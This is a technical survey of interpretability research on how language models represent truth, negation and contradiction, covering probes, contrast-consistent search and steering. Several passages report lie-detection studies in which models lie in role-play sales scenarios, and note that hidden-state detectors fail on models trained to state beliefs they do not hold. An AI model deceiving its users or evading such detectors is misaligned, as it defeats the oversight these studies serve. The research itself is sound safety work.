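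Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features are involved, truth and another that might be close association, like that between "Beijing" and "China". These words are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false. The probability of the text also relates to truth in opposite ways for statements and their negations. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. For statements about Spanish vocabulary and their negations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

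If this explanation is right, training on both statements and their negations should help, because association then no longer predicts the label. It did help, mainly by improving accuracy on negated statements about Spanish words. The same problem occurs without "not". Statements like "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" and statements like "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-seven" also separated by truth in opposite directions in the 13B model, but in a common direction in the 70B model.

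Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these directions. They added each one to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model's answer moved from its usual value for false statements towards its value for true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a logistic probe's direction moved it 13% of the way when trained on affirmative statements about cities, and 33% when trained on both polarities. The difference between the average true and average false hidden states moved it 77% and 85% of the way, respectively.

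This shows that the directions influence the answer, but perhaps not purely through truth. A direction that separates likely from unlikely text, fitted without any factual statements, moved the answer 70% of the way. Truth and likelihood almost coincide for affirmative statements about Spanish words, so repeating the test on the negated statements, where they differ, would be more informative.

### A general direction and one that flips

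Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put the two features into a formula. They approximate the hidden state of a statement by

$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state for statements of the same topic and polarity, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues choose the two vectors that minimize the total squared error of this approximation.

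A made-up example with two numbers per hidden state shows why a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails. Let $\mu$ be zero, $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. The affirmative statements then differ along $t_G + t_P = (1, 2)$, which we take as the direction the probe learns.

| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | Hidden state | Score along (1, 2) | Score along $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Madrid is the capital of Spain." | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
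| "Barcelona is the capital of Spain." | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| "Madrid is not the capital of Spain." | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |
| "Barcelona is not the capital of Spain." | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |

The probe classifies only the two affirmative statements correctly, while $t_G$ classifies all four correctly. The second number in the hidden state is 2 for both sentences about Madrid and −2 for both about Barcelona. So a statement's position along $t_P$ depends on whether it would be true without the "not", which is very close to the association Marks and Tegmark had in mind.

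The formula also fits what they saw at different depths. The step from false to true is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. The dot product of the two steps is

$$4\,\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\big)$$

The steps are therefore at right angles when $t_G$ and $t_P$ have the same length, point in roughly opposite directions when $t_P$ is longer, and become more aligned as $t_P$ shrinks. On this reading, LLaMA-2-13B first represents whether the city and country belong together, and the truth of the whole sentence becomes the larger difference only in later layers. Fitting both vectors at every layer could test this inference from the formula.

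Some models may not follow this sequence. Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers still did worse than chance on negated facts at layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, where the sequence would predict agreement. They used a different model and token, and a non-linear classifier, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other.

Bürger and colleagues fitted the vectors at the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

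| Model | Layer used | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | 14 of 40 | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 13 of 32 | 41% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 16 of 28 | 57% |
| Gemma-2-27B-Instruct | about 20 of 46 | 43% |

Layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B is close to layer 14, where Zhao and colleagues' probe best detected conflicts with memory in the same architecture. Layer 12 is also close to the layers where attention adds the effect of "not".

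In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the general direction separated true from false statements of both polarities with an AUC of 0.98. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones, so it ranked the negated ones almost perfectly in reverse. The two directions accounted for most of the systematic difference between true and false statements across six topics, but only about 10% of the total variation in the hidden states, so clustering could easily miss them.

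Adding German translations and sentences with "and" or "or" did not reveal a third major direction. Even after Bürger and colleagues removed the first two, a probe could separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not work on other topics. So they claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. Comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separated along $t_G$ alone, as if the model represented them as neither affirmative nor negated.

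They then built a classifier, TTPD, from the general direction and another that distinguishes negated from affirmative statements. On topics left out of training, TTPD was 93.9% accurate and an ordinary logistic probe was 94.6% accurate. They trained both on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. So balanced training data was enough to fix the failure on negations, and modelling the two directions explicitly did not improve accuracy further on this test.

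TTPD was better than logistic regression at detecting the model's own lies. The researchers gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct role-play scenarios, such as selling a house with a hidden termite problem, and applied the classifiers to its replies. TTPD classified 93.8% of the clear cases correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression. However, one researcher had sorted the 208 replies by hand, and only 104 were clear enough to count. The model also lied in most scenarios with an incentive to lie, so a classifier could score well by detecting the incentive. TTPD classified about 82% of the honest replies from such scenarios correctly, but there were only six, too few to rule this out.

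### What later work changed

Two studies from 2026 suggest that Bürger and colleagues were too optimistic when they wrote that their result brought general-purpose lie detection within reach. In one of them, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight published probes, and many failed to flag the falsehoods. The failures were worst when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. That comparison is fairer because a probe can't do well on it just by detecting that the model is playing a conspiracy theorist.

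The second paper, which Bürger also co-wrote, recommends training on data where truth doesn't coincide with other concepts. This extends the lesson about negation to a new confounder.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that, when a prompt told the model to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector that relied on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold one belief and state another. A judge that read the models' written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study had used that reasoning to verify what the models believed.

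Both results concern lying, which involves more than whether a sentence is true, so they are stronger evidence against using a truth direction to detect lies than against the formula for simple factual statements.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) ask why a model trained only to predict text would represent truth. They trained a one-layer transformer on data where true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false. In such data, knowing whether the text so far is true helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts, and only much later learned to separate true from false statements linearly. This is one way a truth representation could arise, and the researchers report a matching pattern in pretrained models.

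### Finding a direction without labels

The probes described so far need someone to label each statement as true or false. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses only the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Its pairs can be a sentence with and without "not", or a sentence followed by "Yes" and then by "No". A linear probe gives each member of the pair a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training makes this loss small:

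$$L = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small only if the probe is confident that at least one of the two is false. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is

$$(0.9 - 0.8)^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$$

If the probe assigns a probability of 0.5 to both statements, the first term of the loss is 0 but the second is 0.25, so these probabilities don't minimize the loss. If it assigns 0.9 to both, the loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

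Two unwanted kinds of probe also reach zero on this loss. One gives every false statement 1 and every true statement 0, so CCS can find the direction but not which end of it is "true". The other only detects the word "not", giving 1 to every affirmative statement and 0 to every negated one. To rule out the second kind, researchers subtract the average hidden state of the affirmative statements from the hidden state of each affirmative statement, and do the same for the negated statements using their own average.

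Under Bürger and colleagues' formula, CCS should avoid the mistake the early probes made. Negating a statement flips the sign of both $\tau$ and $p$, so $\tau p$ stays the same. The polarity-sensitive direction therefore gives a statement and its negation the same score, which the first term of the CCS loss penalises. Only the general direction gives them opposite scores.

CCS did worse than the methods that use labels. Bürger and colleagues measured its accuracy at 84.8% on unseen topics and 73% on the clear role-play replies. Its accuracy also varied far more between training samples, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 12 points, compared with 0.2 and 1.5 for TTPD. One would expect this if several directions give about equally low loss and the one the probe finds depends on the training sample.

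Farquhar and colleagues raised essentially this objection in 2023. A probe can make both terms of the loss zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions Spain. For every question that mentions Spain, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version, and it does the opposite for all other questions. Its final prediction for a question is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which here is 1 if the question mentions Spain and 0 if it doesn't. The same construction works for any way of sorting the questions into two groups. With ten questions there are 1,024 ways to do that, and the one that matches the truth has the same loss as the other 1,023.

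The objection is correct about the loss, but CCS also requires the probe to be linear, which excludes many of these solutions. A probe that only detects "Spain" gives nearly the same probability to both versions of the question, and if both are 0.99, the loss is 1.94. To get a low loss without tracking truth, a linear probe needs a direction that combines the topic with the "Yes" or "No", and the model may not have one. But models can form such combinations, since truth itself combines the right answer with the answer given.

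Experiments are therefore needed to show whether CCS picks up features other than truth in practice. The extended version of *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), a later paper on CCS, reports that Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS can pick up spurious cues. In 2024, Laurito and colleagues responded with ways of normalising the hidden states to reduce the influence of such cues. Normalisation can remove a distracting feature, but it doesn't make the loss specific to truth.

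### Scoring consistency across polarities

A CCS probe with a low loss on each "Yes"/"No" pair might still accept both a claim and its opposite, because the loss never compares the two claims. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) propose two measures for this in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, the conference version of the same paper. They pair a harmful claim about a social group with a safe one that opposes it, and follow each with "Yes" and "No". This gives four probabilities: $s_Y$ and $s_N$ for the safe claim, and $h_Y$ and $h_N$ for the harmful one.

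Polar Consistency checks whether accepting one claim goes with rejecting the other:

$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_Y - h_N)^2 + (s_N - h_Y)^2\big]\cdot \text{sign}(s_Y - h_Y)\cdot \text{sign}(h_N - s_N)$$

It is close to zero when the probe is consistent, and negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different claims. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both claims or rejects both:

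$$CI = s_Y\, h_Y + s_N\, h_N$$

The first three rows of this table are Sadiekh and colleagues' own examples, and the last follows from the formulas.

| Case | $s_Y$ | $s_N$ | $h_Y$ | $h_N$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently favours the safe claim | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Consistently favours the harmful claim | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
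| Accepts both claims | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Completely undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A Polar Consistency of zero can therefore mean that the probe is perfectly consistent or that it favors neither the statement nor its negation. Sadiekh and colleagues warn against relying on either measure alone and combine them with the probe's accuracy at telling safe claims from harmful ones.

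They trained a probe at every layer of 16 models. In the seven larger models (Llama-3-8B and Gemma 2 variants, with 26 to 42 layers), accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the layers and exceeded 62.5% in about half. In the nine smaller models, only 1.6% of layers reached 75%. According to the extended version, models that generate text separated the claims best in their middle layers. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, separated them most clearly, with accuracy above 80% and a Contradiction Index below 0.4. The researchers grouped layers into four bands by relative depth, so their results don't identify a single best layer to compare with layer 12 of 32 in LLaMA3-8B.

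Even accurate probes separated statements from their negations only modestly. Across the layers of larger models where probes reached at least 75% accuracy, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of an undecided probe. A perfectly consistent probe would score 0.41 if it assigned a probability of about 0.71 to one claim and 0.29 to its opposite.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.27 and the Contradiction Index by 0.32 on average. Switching between negated and reworded pairs changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. The probes seem to depend on the opposition in meaning that "not" provides.

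The probes may still not be measuring truth. In the dataset built with "not", many pairs aren't strict negations. For example, it pairs "Women are not suited for leadership roles" with "Women excel in leadership roles", and a probe might separate these by tone. The control, which replaces "not" with "ttt", is some evidence against this explanation because it keeps words like "excel". But safe and harmful claims differ in more ways than true and false ones do, so these results are weaker evidence about truth directions than tests on capitals or chemical symbols.

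### Changing the definition of truth

Some statements are neither true nor false in the ordinary sense, and a truth direction might depend on how the researcher labels them. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this on sixteen open models in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. "Stability" here means that a probe's verdicts stay the same when the definition of truth changes, not that they stay the same across layers. For each combination of model and dataset, they used only the layer that best separated true statements from the rest, and they kept the hidden states fixed.

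They first trained a linear probe to separate true statements, both affirmative and negated, from all others, including false statements, statements about well-known fictions ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and statements about invented names that no model could have seen ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They then relabelled one of these other groups as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many of the actually true statements it classified differently. As a control, they relabelled random vectors whose mean and spread were similar to those of real hidden states.

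| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medical uses of drugs | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.6% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Well-known fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| Random vectors | 2.9% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

(These percentages come from the paper's counts. In a few places its text gives slightly different figures, such as 8.2% for fictional word definitions.)

For word definitions, relabelling the invented names rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees in some models. About a third of the true definitions changed from "true" to "not true", even though their own labels had not changed.

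Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Bikini Bottom appears many times in the models' training data, and statements about it form a cluster far from factual ones. Statements about Norminsk lie close to both true and false statements, so a flat boundary has to rotate sharply to include them while still excluding the false ones.

Group size probably matters too. The word-definition data contain 3,500 statements with invented names and only 2,469 true ones, so after relabelling, the statements with invented names made up most of the "true" class. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same data contain 2,448 fictional statements, and relabelling those changed only 9% of the verdicts. Repeating the experiment with groups of equal size would show how much of the 40.6% comes from the models and how much from the mix of training examples.

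## Contradictions within a single text

When a text contradicts itself, a model can compare the two claims directly. Researchers first looked for the layers that do this in BERT, using pairs of sentences. More recent studies use philosophical puzzles and sets of conflicting documents.

### Inference labels in BERT

The three labels in SNLI and similar inference datasets are entailment, contradiction and neutral. If the premise is "The three children are not holding plants", then "The three children are not holding flowers" is an entailment, "The three children are holding flowers" is a contradiction, and "The three children are hungry" is neutral. BERT's base version has 12 layers. Its tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so information about a conflict can reach the vectors of both sentences. This can't happen in models whose tokens can attend only to earlier ones.

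Early studies of BERT's layers gave little guidance on where to look for the contradiction label. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained classifiers at every layer for tasks such as finding names and working out which words refer to the same thing. On the easiest task, labelling parts of speech, the classifier was already 89% correct at layer 0, before any attention. *BERTnesia* (2020) reviews this and similar studies and reports that they agree that basic grammatical patterns appear in the lower layers but conflict on meaning. Some found meaning spread evenly over the layers, while others found it in the last one.

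In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) probed for an inference label directly. Each of their 2,678 examples is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, with one sentence using a more general word than the other. "Holding flowers" entails "holding plants", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the entailment. A BERT model trained on SNLI correctly labelled 94.4% of the examples without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it, so it almost always answered as if "not" were absent. Only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences, so training on SNLI does little to teach a model this reversal.

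After further training on negated examples, BERT scored 90.0% on negated examples with new word pairs. Geiger and colleagues then trained probes on this model. The correct label was readable in every layer at every position they tested, except in layers 1 to 4 of 12 at the marker that BERT places before the first word. That marker starts with the same vector for every text and gets all its information about the text through attention. Some of the early readability at the other positions may come from chance patterns in the data, because a BERT model with no pretraining scored 62.3%. The examples are all labelled entailment or neutral, so the result shows how early an inference label can become readable but doesn't cover contradiction.

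### Philosophical puzzles in Gemma 3

Lee studied contradiction in a more recent model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers and processes text from left to right. The study used 85 texts based on 17 well-known logical, philosophical and linguistic cases. Each case has a standard wording, three rewordings, and a coherent control on the same topic. One case is "A barber shaves all and only villagers who do not shave themselves." Its control describes a barber who shaves the villagers who ask him to but doesn't shave himself.

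The model was prompted to classify each text as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined. A contradiction asserts conditions that can't all hold, such as that a figure is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. A paradox arises from self-reference, circularity, infinity or a system of rules, as in "This sentence is false." An underdetermined text doesn't contradict itself but raises a real conceptual question, such as whether a ship is the same ship after all its planks are replaced.

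Gemma gave the expected label for 47 of the 85 texts, or 55.3%. It called most of them paradoxes:

| Expected label | Texts | Texts that Gemma called a paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 17 | 8 |
| Contradiction | 24 | 12 |
| Paradox | 32 | 31 |
| Underdetermined | 12 | 7 |

The model gave 47 correct answers, of which 31 were for paradoxes, 7 for coherent texts, and only 9 for the 36 contradictory and underdetermined texts. If we count only whether it called a text coherent, its accuracy was 82.4%, but its balanced accuracy was 0.67 because it recognised 92.6% of the problematic texts and only 41.2% of the coherent ones.

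Lee trained linear probes at the final prompt token to separate coherent texts from all other texts, keeping every version of a case on the same side of the train-test split. Balanced accuracy was 0.50 before the first layer, 0.69 at layer 12 of 34, 0.79 at layer 18, and 0.76 after the last layer. The peak was unlikely to be due to chance, according to a permutation test that corrected for the number of depths tested.

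A second set of probes predicted what the model was about to answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Their scores stayed near chance through much of the early network, then rose abruptly and peaked at 0.92 at layer 17 of 34. This peak is uncertain because the model labeled only 12 texts coherent, which leaves two or three per test fold. In a fold with two, misclassifying one lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.75, and the fold scores at layer 17 ranged from 0.75 to 1.00.

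The two peaks are one layer apart, so the coherence probe might be detecting the model's own verdict. But a probe that recovered only the final verdict would score 0.67, well below the coherence probe's 0.79. The coherence probe could still be detecting how close the model came to answering "coherent". Gemma gave that answer so rarely that some coherent texts may have narrowly missed it, and a probe with a lower cut-off could classify those texts correctly.

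### Coherent texts that are all controls

The study's main weakness is that the coherent texts are all controls, while the other texts are all puzzles or rewordings of puzzles. The liar sentence and the Ship of Theseus appear in many books, while "The previous sentence is false" appears in far fewer. A probe could therefore reach 0.79 by detecting resemblance to a famous puzzle, even if the model did not represent any inconsistency. Some of the rewordings are also questions, whereas the example controls are all statements.

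Lee acknowledges this confound but argues that classifiers trained only on surface features make it less of a concern. A classifier using only the number of tokens scored 0.54, one using words and word pairs scored 0.49, and one using short strings of characters scored 0.52. These results rule out length and a few giveaway words as explanations. They are a weak test of anything subtler, because each classifier had only about 68 training texts, and texts about barbers share few words with texts about ships. A language model has been trained on enough philosophy to recognise a puzzle from very different wording.

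A better set would include coherent famous texts and incoherent newly invented ones. Lee suggests pairs that balance the two roles, and invented worlds with rules given in the prompt. The same sentence could then be consistent under one set of rules and contradictory under another, which would remove most of the surface cues.

### No clean clusters

Lee plotted the hidden states along the two directions in which they vary most, and the texts did not separate into four groups by label. Paradoxes clustered at several layers, but contradictions and underdetermined texts were mixed together, as were the texts that the model classified correctly and incorrectly. This is consistent with the model's tendency to label all of them as paradoxes.

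The plot at layer 12 of 34 is misleading because it mostly arranges the texts by vector length. Its two directions capture 94.3% of the variation, but the first alone accounts for 92.2% and has a correlation of 0.99995 with vector length. When every vector was scaled to length 1, the first direction accounted for only 26.1%. The probe at the same layer still separated coherent texts from the others to some extent.

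Lee judged by eye that there were no clusters, looking at two directions out of 2,560, and did not compute a clustering measure such as the adjusted Rand index. At layer 33 those two directions capture only 52.4% of the variation, and the labels might separate better along other directions.

Lee also looked for sparse autoencoder features that respond to particular labels at layer 12, using a published autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which about 11 were active per text. For each label, Lee selected the two features whose activation stood out most. Most of the selected features were active for nearly every text and differed only in strength, and several of these also correlated with vector length, by up to 0.91.

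Two features for paradox were more selective. Feature 753 was active on 9% of the paradoxes and no other texts, and feature 1105 was active on 25% of the paradoxes and 6 to 8% of the rest. But there were only 32 paradoxes, so feature 753 was active on just three texts. If a feature responds to three of the 85 texts at random, the chance that all three are paradoxes is about 5%, and the autoencoder has thousands of features, so some could show this pattern by chance. The three texts could also be rewordings of a single case. Lee calls these features candidates and does not claim that the model has "paradox neurons".

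### Impossible and merely false

Lee concludes that the model detects a problem in a text more readily than it identifies what the problem is. The model might use a shared signal for violated expectations, or instruction training might have taught it to answer "paradox" to anything puzzling.

The 85 texts can't show whether the model represents impossibility differently from ordinary falsehood, because none of the four labels is for statements that are possible but false, such as "Barcelona is the capital of Spain".

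*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) provides some evidence on how models represent impossibility, using sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), the researchers compared the internal states that several open models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, produced for sentences from different categories. They computed a direction for each pair of neighbouring categories and checked which human judgements matched a sentence's position along each direction.

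In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, the direction from probable to improbable matched people's ratings of how likely an event was, and little else. The direction from improbable to impossible correlated with likelihood, but also with how easily people could imagine the event, whether the sentence made sense, and how grammatical it was. The direction from impossible to inconceivable mainly tracked how easy the event was to imagine. So the models respond to more than likelihood, but the paper doesn't find a direction specific to impossibility.

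Output probabilities separate the categories less well. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) reports conditions in which every model tested did worse than chance. The models assigned higher probabilities to impossible sentences, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by ...", than to unlikely ones, such as one in which an explorer gives the ticket. Presumably "brake" gets a high probability because it is closely related to "car". Associated words can similarly cause a model to make errors about whether a negated sentence is true.

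### Six kinds of conflicting passages

Many real contradictions are spread over several passages. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,781 samples from ten existing datasets. Each sample has a question or task and several conflicting passages. About 30% of the samples are partly synthetic, with conflicting statements or dates supplied by GPT-5. The researchers call a conflict implicit if finding it takes at least two steps of inference.

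| Type | How the passages conflict | Average passages | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Some are factually wrong | 2.66 | 37.1% |
| Inferential | Reasoning from them leads to incompatible conclusions | 5.66 | 25.4% |
| Temporal | Each was true at a different time | 2.26 | 93.5% |
| Granularity | They answer at different levels of detail | 5.36 | 7.4% |
| Perspective | They take opposing stances | 4.48 | 49.5% |
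| Ambiguity | They describe different people or things with the same name | 2.94 | 0% |

Half of these types are not contradictions in the strict sense. Temporal passages can all be true because they concern different times. One ambiguity sample describes a musician and a rugby player, both named Peter Cusack, and both descriptions are true. The answers in a granularity sample are compatible by definition, for example when one names a broad syndrome and the other names the specific disease.

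Yang and colleagues made a consistent version of each sample and trained linear probes to tell the two apart, using the last token's hidden state at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The probes' AUC exceeded 0.85 for most types of conflict in the middle to late layers. It peaked earliest for temporal and ambiguity conflicts and later for inferential and misinformation conflicts. For granularity conflicts, it fell and then rose, while for perspective conflicts it peaked in the middle layers and then declined. The order was similar in GPT-OSS-20B, which has fewer layers. Yang and colleagues describe these depths in words and curves rather than exact layer numbers, so they are hard to compare closely with layer 18 of 34 in Gemma.

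They explain the order by difficulty. They say temporal and ambiguity conflicts contain explicit markers that early layers can process, and cite Tenney and colleagues for this. They say the other two types need reasoning or world knowledge from deeper layers.

### Dates and missing passages

There may be a simpler explanation, because Yang and colleagues built the consistent versions by keeping the question and removing passages until no conflict remained. For a temporal sample, they kept only the passages that fit one date, and for an ambiguity sample, only those about one person or thing. These samples have two or three passages on average, so the consistent version must often contain just one. A probe could then separate the versions by detecting a second date, a second biography, or simply a longer prompt.

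In the inferential samples that come from logic problems, Yang and colleagues removed only the one or two statements that GPT-5 had added. The conflicting and consistent versions are therefore much more alike, so a probe would probably need deeper layers to tell them apart even if no layer compared the claims. They do not report how well a classifier based on length or words can separate the versions.

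Two results suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. In some misinformation samples, GPT-5 wrote as many false statements as there were true ones, so removing the false ones halves the evidence, yet misinformation became readable only in late layers. Removing opposing articles also shortens the perspective samples from AllSides, which collects news articles from the left, centre and right, but the probe's AUC stayed near chance at every depth. Length would be a poor cue there because news articles vary so much, but the probe evidently can't detect every missing passage.

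Dates seem a better explanation for the temporal samples. The researchers attribute the early readability to explicit markers, but they also classify 93.5% of these conflicts as implicit. Both claims can be right if the markers are dates. In one sample, the question is which university a researcher called Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. One passage places him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s, and another, dated December 2038, celebrates his 14 years at Macquarie University. The dates are easy to spot, but you have to subtract 14 from 2038 to see that the second passage covers 2030. An early layer could represent both dates without representing how the claims relate.

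The evidence that implicit conflicts are harder to detect has similar problems. Yang and colleagues compare two sources of inferential conflicts. In EntailmentBank, where the conflict is explicit, the AUC was high at every layer. In FOLIO, where it is implicit, the AUC was lower in the early layers and declined again in the last ones. But the instructions for creating FOLIO conflicts told GPT-5 to leave the premises unchanged half the time. For an unchanged sample, the conflicting and consistent versions would be identical, so no probe could tell them apart. If half of the pairs were identical and a probe separated all the others perfectly, its AUC would be

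$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

FOLIO's lower scores might therefore come from how the data was constructed, if the researchers kept the unchanged samples. The paper doesn't make clear whether they did. A passage in the appendix indicates that they used the same instructions for EntailmentBank, in which case EntailmentBank's high AUC would suggest that they left the unchanged samples out.

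They make the same comparison for perspective conflicts, where Perspectrum (explicit) had a stable, high AUC and AllSides (implicit) did not. These sources also differ in more than the number of steps, since Perspectrum has sentences that state a position outright, while AllSides has whole news articles that may differ only in emphasis.

Another weakness of the probes is that they may have been trained on the consistent version of a sample and tested on the conflicting one, since the researchers don't mention keeping both versions on the same side of the split. This probably did not inflate the scores, because the two versions share most of their text but have opposite labels, so a probe that memorised the first would tend to misclassify the second.

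A fairer consistent version would replace the conflicting passage instead of removing it. For Mata, the replacement could be a second dated passage that also places him at Macquarie. The two versions would then have the same number of passages and dates, and any difference that a layer still showed between them would have to reflect whether the claims agree.

### Concentrated and dispersed representations

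Yang and colleagues also asked whether conflicts make hidden states vary along a few directions or many. At each layer, they collected the hidden states of all samples of one type as the rows of a matrix and subtracted the average row. A standard decomposition then finds the direction along which the rows vary most, the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. The squared singular value $\sigma_i^2$ measures the variation along direction $i$. The energy ratio is the share that falls on the first ten directions:

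$$ER = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \Delta ER = ER_{\text{conflict}} - ER_{\text{consistent}}$$

For example, take four two-dimensional hidden states at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The variation is 36 along the first direction and 4 along the second, so the ratio for the first direction alone is 36/40 = 0.90. If the points were at (±2, ±2), it would be 0.50.

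A positive $\Delta ER$ means that the conflict samples vary along fewer directions than the consistent ones. Temporal conflicts had a positive $\Delta ER$. Granularity and ambiguity conflicts had a negative $\Delta ER$, so their hidden states were more dispersed. The values for inferential and misinformation conflicts stayed close to zero, and the value for perspective conflicts depended on the layer. The pattern was much the same in GPT-OSS-20B.

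The researchers interpret the temporal result to mean that the model reduces the conflict to a single dimension, the order of events. The energy ratio can't show this, because it measures how much variation the main directions capture, not what they represent. The ratio also describes differences between samples, so a negative value for ambiguity means that prompts about several namesakes differ from one another in more ways than prompts about one person. This is unsurprising because they contain more people.

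Vector length could also affect the ratio. In Gemma, length alone accounted for almost all the variation at layer 12 of 34, and an energy ratio computed there would have been above 0.92 whatever the texts were about. Yang and colleagues subtract the average but don't mention scaling the vectors to equal length. If conflicts changed how much the vectors vary in length, $\Delta ER$ would change even if their directions did not.

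### The pull towards the first passage

When several passages conflict, the hidden state at the final prompt token could reflect all of them equally or favour one. Yang and colleagues tested this by running each passage with the question on its own, which gives a hidden state $a_i$ for passage $i$, and then all the passages together, which gives $c$. The average of the single-passage states, $\mu$, serves as a neutral centre. The pull towards passage $i$ is the cosine similarity between two differences:

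$$b_i = \frac{(c-\mu)\cdot(a_i-\mu)}{\lVert c-\mu\rVert\,\lVert a_i-\mu\rVert}$$

Suppose two passages give the states (3, 0) and (−3, 0) separately, and (1, 1) together. Then $\mu$ is (0, 0), $b_1$ is 0.71 and $b_2$ is −0.71, so the combined state leans towards the first passage.

In both models, the combined state leaned towards the first passage at every layer and for all six types of conflict. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bias is already present in the representations before the model generates its output.

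Part of this lean may come from the fact that tokens can't attend to later ones. The hidden states within the first passage are therefore the same whether or not other passages follow it, provided that the text before it is also the same. The states within the second passage change when the first precedes it, because its tokens can attend to the first. The final token thus attends to the same first-passage states as in the single-passage run. This should bring $c$ somewhat closer to $a_1$, even in a model that used both passages equally for its answer.

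The answers themselves provide separate evidence of a bias. Yang and colleagues estimated each passage's contribution with Shapley values, which average how much adding that passage raises the likelihood of the response over all combinations of the other passages. A separate small model, Llama-3.2-1B, computed the likelihoods. The table gives the first passage's share of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. (The equal shares are approximate, calculated from the average number of passages.)

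| Type | Equal share | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 34% | 69.0% | 59.0% |
| Granularity | 19% | 38.4% | 35.3% |
| Perspective | 22% | 35.0% | 47.4% |

Shuffling is a good control because it separates a passage's position from its content. The first passage still contributed far more than an equal share, so position matters. The drop from 69% to 59% for ambiguity suggests that content also mattered, perhaps because the original order often put the better-known person first. In GPT-OSS-20B, the first passage also contributed most after shuffling, with shares of 55.2%, 27.4% and 46.5%.

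### Steering towards the centre

Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by steering. They used 20% of the data to calculate the average difference between the neutral centre and the combined state at each layer. They scaled this vector to length 1 and added it to the hidden states as the model answered the other 80% of the questions. The method needs no correct answers or retraining, but it does require running each passage separately for the first 20%.

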